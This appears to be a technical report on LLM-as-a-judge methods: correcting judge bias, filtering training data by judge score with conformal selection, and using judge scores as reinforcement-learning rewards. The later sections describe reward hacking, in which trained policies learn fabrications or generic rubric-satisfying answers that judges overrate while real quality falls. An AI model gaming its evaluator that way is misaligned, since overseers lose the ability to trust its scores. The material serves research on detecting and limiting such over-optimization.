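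The guarantee assumes that quality and judge scores have an upper limit, that the judge's mean squared error is small on the starting policy's answers, and that the starting policy produces good answers often enough. The ideal b is about ε/√C, but we usually don't know that value, so we have to tune b on human labels, as we would tune n. The safeguard applies only to the average for a given b. A badly chosen b can do worse than a well-chosen n.

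A related rule, soft best-of-n, picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(S/b). This approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and it gives extreme scores much more weight than the linear rule above does. If scores run from 0 to 1 and b = 0.2, exponential weights can make a rare top-scored answer up to about 148 times as likely as before, while linear weights can make it at most six times as likely. Soft best-of-n is therefore riskier when a few of the judge's highest scores are badly wrong.

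Another option is to score each answer with several judges and use the average or the lowest score. This assumes that the judges make different mistakes. In the example with fake citations, the lowest-score rule would stop the fakes from winning if a second judge checked sources, but not if it also treated them as real.

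## Filtering outputs and building training sets by judge score

The corrected mean estimates how many outputs in a pool are good, but a filter has to identify which ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 unlabelled chatbot replies, the judge passed 80% and the corrected mean was 72%, so about 7,200 replies are good. If these replies split in the same proportions as the 400 labelled ones, keeping only those the judge passes leaves 8,000 replies, 1,200 of them bad, and discards 400 good ones. The share of good replies rises from 72% to 85%. PPI doesn't contribute to this improvement, because it corrects the average without changing any individual verdict.

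### Two judges with the same averages

In the example, the judge wrongly passes 12% of outputs and wrongly fails 4%, so its mean error is 8%. Other judges can have the same mean error and be much better or worse filters.

| | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails | Pass rate | Corrected mean | Good share of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8% | 0% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Judge in the earlier example | 12% | 4% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
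| Judge 2 | 28% | 20% | 80% | 72% | 65% |

Judge 2 passes every bad output and discards only good ones. Of the outputs it keeps, 65% are good, so we would do better with no filter, since 72% of all outputs are good. If a judge passes 80% of outputs and 72% of all outputs are good, it cannot filter better than Judge 1 or worse than Judge 2.

PPI's confidence interval gives some warning about Judge 2. With 400 labels, the margin is 0.028 for Judge 1 and 0.068 for Judge 2, compared with 0.044 from the human labels alone. PPI++ would still get some use out of Judge 2's verdicts, because they have a slightly negative correlation with the human labels and PPI++ gives them a weight of about −0.34.

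For a pass/fail judge, the share of good outputs in the kept set is

θ × sensitivity / (θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)),

where θ is the share of good outputs in the pool. This is higher than θ exactly when Youden's J is positive, meaning that the judge passes a larger share of the good outputs than of the bad ones. So even a very noisy filter makes the kept set purer, as long as it beats chance.

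The purity of the kept set also depends on the pool of answers being filtered. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, lists one AI judge that wrongly accepted 33.6% of answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and wrongly rejected 16.2%. It also lists the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which had a false-positive rate of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers. If we read the false-acceptance figures as shares of the wrong answers and the false-rejection figures as shares of the right ones, we can calculate each filter's effect on different pools.

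| Correct answers in the pool | Lenient judge keeps | Correct among those | Strict model keeps | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 38% | 14% | 88% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 31% | 97% |
| 72% | 70% | 87% | 44% | 99% |

The two profiles come from different data, and the wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. The table also assumes that error rates stay the same as problems get harder. In the review, general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, which suggests that error rates rise. The lenient filter would then do even worse in the top row, where most of what it keeps is already wrong.

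### The best judge for an average may not be the best filter

Suppose Judge 3 passes only 20% of outputs, all of them good. Judge 3 is the better choice for selecting 2,000 training examples from a pool of 10,000, because only 90% of a random 2,000 of Judge 1's picks would be good. Judge 1 is far better for estimating the average, because its squared correlation with the human labels (ρ²) is 0.64, compared with 0.10 for Judge 3. Dorner and colleagues derived a limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) on how much a judge can multiply the value of the labels, which is 2.8 for Judge 1 and 1.1 for Judge 3.

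*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's performance at filtering and at estimating prevalence separately. For filtering, it uses decision consistency, which is how often the judge and the population of human raters make the same decision to allow or suppress an item. For prevalence, it uses the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate. In the paper's experiments, choosing a judge by the usual measures of agreement often doesn't yield one that does well at these tasks. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison in which one judge does better at filtering and another at prevalence.

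In one experiment, five judges rated the toxicity of 200 online comments. The usual procedure, choosing the judge that most often matches the majority human label, always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. Whether Sonnet was a good choice for filtering depended on how the researchers interpreted the human labels. The dataset merges "not toxic" with "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If none would, Sonnet's decision consistency was 0.61 and Mistral Small's was 0.06. If 30% would, Sonnet's was 0.55 and Mistral Small's was 0.84, so the usual procedure picked a judge that was 34.5% worse. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports that the usual procedure picked judges that were up to 31% worse.

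The researchers chose unusually hard comments, which between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. But the estimated prevalence of toxicity was sensitive to the same assumption, doubling when the assumed share rose from zero to 5%.

### Setting a cut-off

To choose a cutoff for a judge's numerical scores, we need to know how good the outputs are at each score. The invented figures below match the earlier example if "pass" means a score of 7 or more.

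| Judge score | Outputs | Good at this score | Good among all outputs with at least this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 97% | 97% |
| 9 | 2,000 | 93% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 85% | 92% |
| 7 | 2,000 | 65% | 85% |
| 6 or less | 2,000 | 20% | 72% |

Suppose keeping a bad output does three times as much harm as keeping a good one does good. An output is then worth keeping if its chance of being good is above 75%. The right cut-off is 8, because only 65% of the outputs that score exactly 7 are good, so including them does more harm than good. This is true even though the last column shows that 85% of the outputs kept with a cut-off of 7 would be good.

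Human labels are therefore most useful near the cut-off. If we label 100 outputs at random from the whole pool, about 20 will have a score of 7, and the estimate of 65% for that score will have a margin of error of 21 points. If we instead label 100 outputs with a score of 7, the margin is 9 points, which is just small enough to exclude 75%. We can first label a small random sample to find roughly where the cut-off lies, then use the remaining labels on the scores around it. We must still choose outputs at random within each score.

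People often disagree about outputs near the cut-off, so it helps to have several people rate each one. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating per item differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on about 30% of items.

A threshold also doesn't transfer to a new judge, prompt or scale. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats the threshold as part of the measuring instrument, together with the model version, prompt and rubric. A high agreement rate at one threshold doesn't validate another.

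### Testing the cut-off

We may instead want the kept set to meet a target, such as at most 10% bad. Choosing the lowest cut-off at which the labelled sample meets the target is too optimistic. It favours cut-offs where the sample happened to contain few errors, which is a form of the winner's curse.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a statistical test instead. Its judges compare two answers, and the system accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence is high enough. The same test works for a filter if we define an error as keeping a bad output, rather than as a verdict that disagrees with people.

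1. Fix a list of cut-offs, from strict to lenient, before looking at the labels.
2. At the strictest cut-off, count the errors among the labelled items above it. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate from the binomial distribution.
3. If the bound is within the target, move to the next cut-off. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, a cut-off passes if 12 of the 200 labelled items above it are errors (6%), because the upper bound on the error rate is 8.8%. With 16 errors (8%), the bound is about 11%, so the cut-off fails even though the observed rate is below the target. A cut-off needs at least 22 labelled items above it to pass, even if none of them are errors.

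Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement with people. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, GPT-4-turbo never reached the target when it judged every item. With the simple method, it covered 57.7% of the items but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. They also tested a cascade of three judges, which passes an item to a stronger judge when the weaker one isn't confident. The cascade covered 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of the splits, in line with the promised 90%.

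The test is valid for any confidence measure, but a poor one leaves few items above the cut-off. The judges' own probabilities overstated how often people would agree. Jung and colleagues got more accurate estimates by prompting the judge five times, with example ratings from a different simulated annotator each time, and averaging the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo, the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement fell from 0.196 to 0.039. These models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is.

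### Conformal selection

A method can have a small error rate over the whole pool but a very high one among the items it selects. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, illustrate this with a search for molecules active against HIV. Only 3% of the molecules in their data were active. They used a standard method calibrated to be wrong on 10% of all molecules, and about 80% of the molecules it selected as active were inactive. Here the method can only err by calling an inactive molecule active, so among 100 molecules it makes about 10 false discoveries and, since only three are active, at most three true ones. At least 10 out of 13 discoveries, or 77%, are then false.

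Conformal selection instead controls the error rate among the selected items. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies it to the outputs of language models and other large models. With an AI judge, it works as follows.

1. Have people label a random sample of n outputs as good or bad, and have the judge score them.
2. Have the judge score the m unlabelled outputs. For each one, count the bad labelled outputs that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by n + 1. This is the output's p-value.
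3. Sort the p-values from low to high. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the highest acceptable share of bad outputs. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once.
4. Keep the k outputs with the lowest p-values.

Take the table of scores above, with n = 400, m = 10,000 and q = 10%, and suppose the labelled sample has exactly the expected proportions. It then contains 20 bad outputs that score 8 or more, so an unlabelled output with a score of 8 has a p-value of 21/401 = 0.052. There are 6,000 unlabelled outputs with at least that score, and 0.10 × 6,000/10,000 = 0.06, so they pass. At a score of 7, the p-value is 49/401 = 0.122, and the limit is only 0.08. The procedure therefore keeps the outputs that score 8 or more. (It needs a rule for ties. Gui and colleagues suggest adding a little random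 noise to the scores, which here would also let in about 300 of the outputs scored 7.)

An output's p-value estimates the share of the pool that is bad and scores at least as high as that output. If the p-value is 0.052 in a pool of 10,000, and 6,000 outputs score at least that high, then about 520 of those 6,000 are bad, or 8.7%. The procedure picks the most lenient cut-off that keeps the estimated share of bad outputs among those selected within q.

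The procedure guarantees that the expected share of bad outputs in the kept set is at most q, counting the share as zero if the set is empty. This holds for any judge and any sample size. For example, 35% of the outputs Judge 2 passes are bad, so with q = 10% the procedure would usually keep nothing.

The main condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the labelled outputs and the new output doesn't depend on their order. Each of the n + 1 outputs is then equally likely to be the bad output with the highest score. The chance that the new output is bad and has one of the r highest scores among the bad outputs is therefore at most r/(n + 1), which makes the p-value valid. For the whole set, the theorem requires exchangeability to hold given the other unlabelled outputs as well.

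Drawing the labelled outputs at random from the same pool satisfies the condition. The shortcuts that undermine PPI, such as reusing old labels or tuning the judge's prompt on the labelled sample, also violate the condition. Gui and colleagues trained the scorer on separate labelled data. Labelling only outputs near the cut-off violates the condition as well, so labels collected that way can't be reused for this procedure.

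The condition also fails if we label all the answers to some prompts and filter the answers to others, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) extends the method to data grouped this way.

### What the guarantee means for a single output

A bound on the share of bad outputs doesn't guarantee that any particular output is good. In the example, the kept set is about 92% good, but the outputs scored 8 are 85% good and those scored 10 are 97% good. Adding the tie-breaking noise also admits about 300 outputs scored 7, which are only 65% good, because the better outputs keep the whole set within the 10% limit. The procedure treats two outputs with the same score alike, even if one is excellent and the other contains a fabricated source.

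The bound also holds on average over repeated draws of the data, so a particular kept set can contain more than 10% bad outputs. Jung and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, because their test limits the chance of choosing a cut-off whose true error rate exceeds the target. Neither method identifies which accepted items are wrong.

The type of cut-off also matters. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) contrasts the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off with a fixed one, such as keeping every output with a p-value below 0.10. The fixed cut-off limits the chance that any given output is both bad and kept, but if good outputs are rare, most of the kept outputs can still be bad, as with the HIV molecules.

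Someone building a training set may worry more about losing good data. Jin and Candès point out that reversing the sign of the outcome bounds the share of good items among those discarded. In the four-cell example, 400 of the 2,000 discarded replies (20%) are good, so the judge's own cut-off would miss a 10% target. Human graders can then review the outputs that neither procedure can place with confidence.

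### Experiments with judge-filtered data

Developers already filter data this way, often with only a limited check of the judge. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to filter synthetic training examples, each a record of an AI agent's steps. The judge passed 2,871 examples and found at least one error in 1,542. On a random sample of 100 taken before filtering, GPT-6 Sol made the same decision 91% of the time. The choice between these two judges therefore affects few decisions, but their agreement doesn't measure how many bad examples both would pass. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, so shared mistakes could be common.

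*ToolPRMBench* (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check candidate items for a benchmark of tool-using agents. The researchers kept items that all three models approved, discarded items that all three rejected, and sent some of the rest to human reviewers. In a sample of 100 results that the models had verified, 96% agreed with human judgments. Comparing results with human judgments is a better check than comparing two models, but a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 96% from, say, 92%.

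To evaluate a filter, we also need to know how many good items it removes. *DKL* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate question–answer pairs in a test set from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. It also shrank one dataset from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. If 10% of the first dataset was ill-formed, the filter removed about 30 bad pairs and 82 good ones. Losing that many good pairs may be acceptable for a clean test set, but it's a large loss when training data is scarce.

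Of these studies, *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) comes closest to showing that a noisy filter helps training. It generated extra examples for SNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only those that every judge on a panel accepted.

| Judges | Examples kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
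| Both of these and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

The strictest filter discarded 60% of the examples that Gemma alone would have kept, and reported accuracy rose by 1.1 points. But the paper describes measuring accuracy "on the remaining items". If the filter also removed test items, accuracy could have risen only because the judges agree on easier items. The result would be more convincing with a fixed test set and a comparison with a random subset of the same size. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) uses a similar design for code verified by test cases. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B on three datasets, each with one solution per problem, and tests the resulting models on the same 105 programming problems.

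A weak judge can also make training data worse. *ARHN* (2026) cleaned the training data of a search model, in which some passages marked as irrelevant answered the question. One such passage, for a query about medicines that cause an irregular heartbeat, said that lithium can do so. Removing such passages should help, but smaller judges removed or relabelled more passages and seemed to make more mistakes. Qwen3-8B removed 3.9 "irrelevant" passages per query and relabelled another 3.1 as relevant, while Qwen3-32B removed 2.2 and relabelled 1.6. The paper links this pattern to worse training data from the smaller judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reach more favourable conclusions about noisy judges, but they study rewards in reinforcement learning, not filtering.

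Even if every answer the judge keeps is good, the kept answers can be a biased sample of the good ones. Suppose half of the good answers in a pool use markdown, and the judge passes 95% of those but only 70% of the good answers in plain prose. Then 58% of the good answers in the training set use markdown, and a model trained on them will probably write more of it. Labelling the kept answers as good or bad wouldn't reveal this bias. We can find it by comparing the format, length and topic of the good answers before and after filtering, which requires human labels on a random sample of the discarded answers too.

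## Using judge scores as the reward in reinforcement learning

Subtracting PPI's correction from every judge score makes no difference to reinforcement learning that uses those scores as rewards. The correction also goes out of date during training, because the policy learns to write the kinds of answers that the judge overrates.

### Why a constant correction cancels

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt. Training tries to raise the expected score, which is the sum of π(y) × S(y) over all possible answers. The gradient (∇) is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the expected score fastest:

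∇(expected score) = Σ S(y) × ∇π(y).

If we subtract a constant c from every score, the gradient changes by −c × Σ ∇π(y). The probabilities π(y) always add up to 1, so Σ ∇π(y) = 0 and the gradient stays the same.

Training algorithms estimate this gradient from a sample of answers. Adding a constant to every score can make the estimate more or less noisy, but it doesn't change the estimate's average. Most algorithms already reduce the noise by subtracting an estimate of the average score, which doesn't require human labels.

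In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the constant cancels exactly, even within a single sample. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of answers and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Subtracting c from every score lowers each score and the group mean equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages stay the same, even if c differs from prompt to prompt. Multiplying every score by a positive weight, as PPI++ does, also leaves the advantages unchanged because the weight cancels.

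The three answers from the start of the report show the effect.

| Answer | Human label | Judge score | Advantage from judge scores | Advantage after subtracting 0.2 | Advantage from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +1.22 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.22 | −1.22 |

With or without the correction, training makes C more probable, although it is the worst answer.

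Calibrating the judge's scores with a curve can change training even when it preserves the order of the outputs, because advantages depend on the gaps between scores. Suppose three outputs score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and human labels show that outputs with those scores are worth 0.40, 0.70 and 0.72 on average. Using these values as rewards raises the advantage of the output scored 0.8 from 0 to 0.64 and lowers that of the output scored 1.0 from 1.22 to 0.77. The output scored 1.0 still has the largest advantage, but by a much smaller margin.

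If all the answers in a group are equally good and the judge's scores differ only by a little random noise, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be for real differences in quality. If all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group.

Training often includes a KL penalty, and a constant cancels there as well. The policy now maximizes

expected score − β × KL(π, π₀),

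where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a closed form, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use as their starting point:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(S(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the score, which gives S(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

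β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π*, where the KL divergence is zero. Subtracting c from every score multiplies each exp(S(y)/β) by exp(−c/β). Z changes by the same factor, so π* stays the same. Rescaling the scores does change π*, because doubling them has the same effect as halving β.

These proofs require every answer to receive the same constant. Suppose the correction subtracts 0.08 from a pass/fail judge's scores, and the training code gives unreadable answers a reward of 0 without sending them to the judge. A failed answer then gets −0.08, so writing something unreadable gets a higher reward than attempting an answer that fails. Clipping the corrected scores or giving the reward at every step of a task can also make a constant affect training.

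Apart from such accidents, a human correction can affect training only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. Debiased training losses are meant to provide such a correction.

### How training creates new judge error

The closed form also tells us how the mean judge error changes as the reward gains influence over the policy. Let t = 1/β be the reward strength, so the policy at strength t is

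π_t(y) = π₀(y) × exp(t × S(y)) / Z(t).

At t = 0, this is the starting policy. As t increases, the probability of an answer grows at the rate

π_t(y) × (S(y) − average score at strength t),

so answers that score above the current average become more common and the others become rarer. To find how the average of any quantity f changes, we multiply this rate by f(y) and add up over all answers. The result is the covariance of f with the judge score:

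rate of change of the average of f = Cov_t(f, S).

The subscript t means that the covariance is over answers from the policy at strength t. Since S = Y + e, the identity gives three rates.

| Average of | Rate of change as reward strength rises |
|---|---|
| Judge score (S) | Var_t(S) |
| Quality (Y) | Var_t(Y) + Cov_t(Y, e) |
| Judge error (e) | Var_t(e) + Cov_t(Y, e) |

We compute these variances and covariances among answers to the same prompt, then average the rates across prompts. A judge error that is the same for every answer has no variance, so training can't increase it. Any other error grows unless the judge underrates good answers often enough to offset the error's variance.

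In the normal model from the best-of-n section, quality and error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying a normal density by exp(t × Y) shifts its mean by t and leaves its variance at 1. Mean quality and mean error therefore each rise by t, so the mean judge score rises by 2t. Each shift has a KL divergence of t²/2, for a total of t².

| KL divergence | Rise in judge score | Rise in quality | Rise in judge error | Rise in quality with a perfect judge |
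|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

At a KL of 1, the judge score has risen by 2, but quality has risen by only 1. The mean error on the starting policy's answers was 0, so a correction measured there is now off by 1. Labelling a random sample of the trained policy's answers would give the right correction for its average. The last column shows the effect of the judge's noise. At every KL, the policy gains 71% of the quality it would have gained with a perfect judge, which equals the within-prompt correlation (0.71).

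Quality falls when Cov_t(Y, S) is negative, or equivalently when

Cov_t(Y, e) < −Var_t(Y).

In words, the judge's error must fall by more than a point on average for each extra point of quality, so that better answers get lower scores. This can't happen if quality and error are independent, because exp(t × S) then splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error. The two therefore stay independent at every t, and quality rises at the rate Var_t(Y), which is never negative.

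The covariance can start positive and turn negative later, because it depends on the current policy's answers. Suppose 60% of the starting policy's answers are mediocre (quality 0.4), 39% are good (0.8), and 1% contain a convincing fabrication (0.1). The judge scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third kind 1.0.

| Reward strength (t) | Fabrications | Judge score | Quality | Mean judge error | Within-prompt correlation |
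|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 | −0.62 |
| 30 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 | −1.00 |

Quality peaks at 0.71 when t is about 7. Until then, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, because the judge correctly scores the good ones higher. Once few mediocre answers remain, training mostly shifts the policy from good answers to fabrications, which the judge scores higher still. An audit of the starting policy would have shown a within-prompt correlation of 0.90 and a mean error of 0.01. Applying the correction from that audit at t = 30 would give an estimate of 0.97 for a policy whose real quality is 0.16.

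Actual training follows this path only roughly. It estimates the gradient from samples, and all prompts share the same weights, so behavior rewarded on one prompt can spread to others. The signs of the covariances are still a useful guide to what a reward reinforces.

### What a KL penalty can do about it

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the judge is presumably most accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may not help at all if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed.

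To see why, suppose the policy moves a small probability α to answers that score above some high value x and otherwise stays the same. If the starting policy writes such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is about α × log(α/q), and the average score rises by at least about α × x. With the heavy tail used earlier, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x², setting x = 1,000,000 and α = 1/100,000 raises the average score by 10 or more at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Only one answer in 100,000 changes, so average quality hardly changes. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a KL divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50.

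The policy can get an even higher score with an even smaller KL by choosing a larger x, so a KL penalty of any strength can't prevent this. The closed form for the best policy is also undefined, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every β when the score is heavy-tailed.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The judge scores of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For the conclusion about quality, the heavy tail must come from the error, and quality itself must be light-tailed. Error and quality don't have to be independent.
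- The theorem says that policies with high scores, low KL and no gain in quality exist. It doesn't say that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both keep growing.
- The scores have no upper limit, so the result doesn't apply to a judge with a fixed scale.

Kwa and colleagues prove a result for a KL penalty much like their result for a score threshold. Quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

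They also searched directly for token sequences to which the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gives unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That gain would be too small to justify the divergence under a KL penalty, although a different search might find better sequences.

When judge scores and labels both run from 0 to 1, a small KL limits how much the mean judge error can change. Pinsker's inequality implies that the change is at most √(2 × KL). This limit is 0.2 at a KL of 0.02. At a KL of 0.64, which best-of-4 already reaches, it is above 1, which is too large to be useful. The guarantee is therefore too weak for most training runs.

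A limited scale also doesn't prevent the more ordinary failure in the table of fabrications. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge that graded from 0 to 9, and used gpt-oss-120b for the gold score. The gold score showed the same kind of over-optimization with no KL penalty and with each of four KL weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Heavy tails can't explain this, since no error could exceed 9 points. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

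### Training against a cheap judge

Several experiments from 2026 use rubrics as rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for responses to one prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain warning sign. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions outside the training data, 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard for the medical runs and 368 from ResearchQA for the science runs. They treated Sonnet's grades as the gold score, but used Sonnet only for these checks because it costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

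With the 8-billion-parameter model and medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points, so a correction measured at the start would have been about 15 points too small by the end. In science, the gold score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600. Scores on the training rubrics stayed high throughout, averaging 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps.

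The widening gap supports the argument about constants. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would move its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They can't rule out that Sonnet's errors changed as the policy changed. However, late answers in the ordinary runs were mostly generic structure with little content, which makes a real loss of quality plausible.

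Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria at each step, leaving out the same criteria for every answer in a group. If each criterion has the same chance of being left out, the average difference in reward between two answers shrinks by a common factor but keeps its sign. Dropout therefore adds noise without correcting the judge. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion, though they present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

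Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8B model's gold score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, and the science run with dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Without dropout, stopping the science run near its peak would have given 67.5%, compared with an average of 57.4% late in the run with dropout. That peak is probably partly luck, because it is the best of about 30 checkpoints, but luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference. Using periodic gold scores to decide when to stop seems more valuable here than dropout, though each setting had only one training run.

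### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's strength and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on medical or science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold score.

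At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and computed the share that all three panel members rejected. They also asked frontier models to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 without showing them the rubric.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
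| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score of the medical run | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

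The stronger judge worked well by the rubric's standard. Its reward and the panel's rose together, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score lost a quarter of its gain between step 200 and step 450. Based on their agreement rates before training, the judges seemed moderately different, but GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the stronger judge during training.

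The last two rows, however, show that overall quality fell in all four runs. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on being correct or on leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even when a judge applies such a rubric perfectly, its scores differ from overall quality, and this error tends to be larger for long answers with many claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe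 this evidence as correlational.

We also don't know whether people would agree with the panel that saw the rubric or the one that didn't. The researchers compared panel members with human experts on individual criteria and found that they agreed about as much as the experts agreed with each other. That supports the gold score for the rubric, but we can't infer from it how well the models judge overall quality.

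In the same runs, the researchers tested a way to detect the peak without a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. The difference tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run, and indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of that score's peak. However, it only measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

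### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues used the gold judge gpt-oss-120b to label training examples for smaller judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. To avoid ties between answers, they used the judge's expected score as the reward, which is the average of the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one.

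With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum reward of 9 from their judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but the gold score still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, and rose faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

Checking the judges on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have predicted this difference. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement with the gold judge (where 100 is perfect) was 87.8 for the 14B non-reasoning judge and 85.9 for the 4B reasoning judge. These answers came from other models, so the figures don't cover the unusual answers that a policy learns to write when it is trained to increase its reward.

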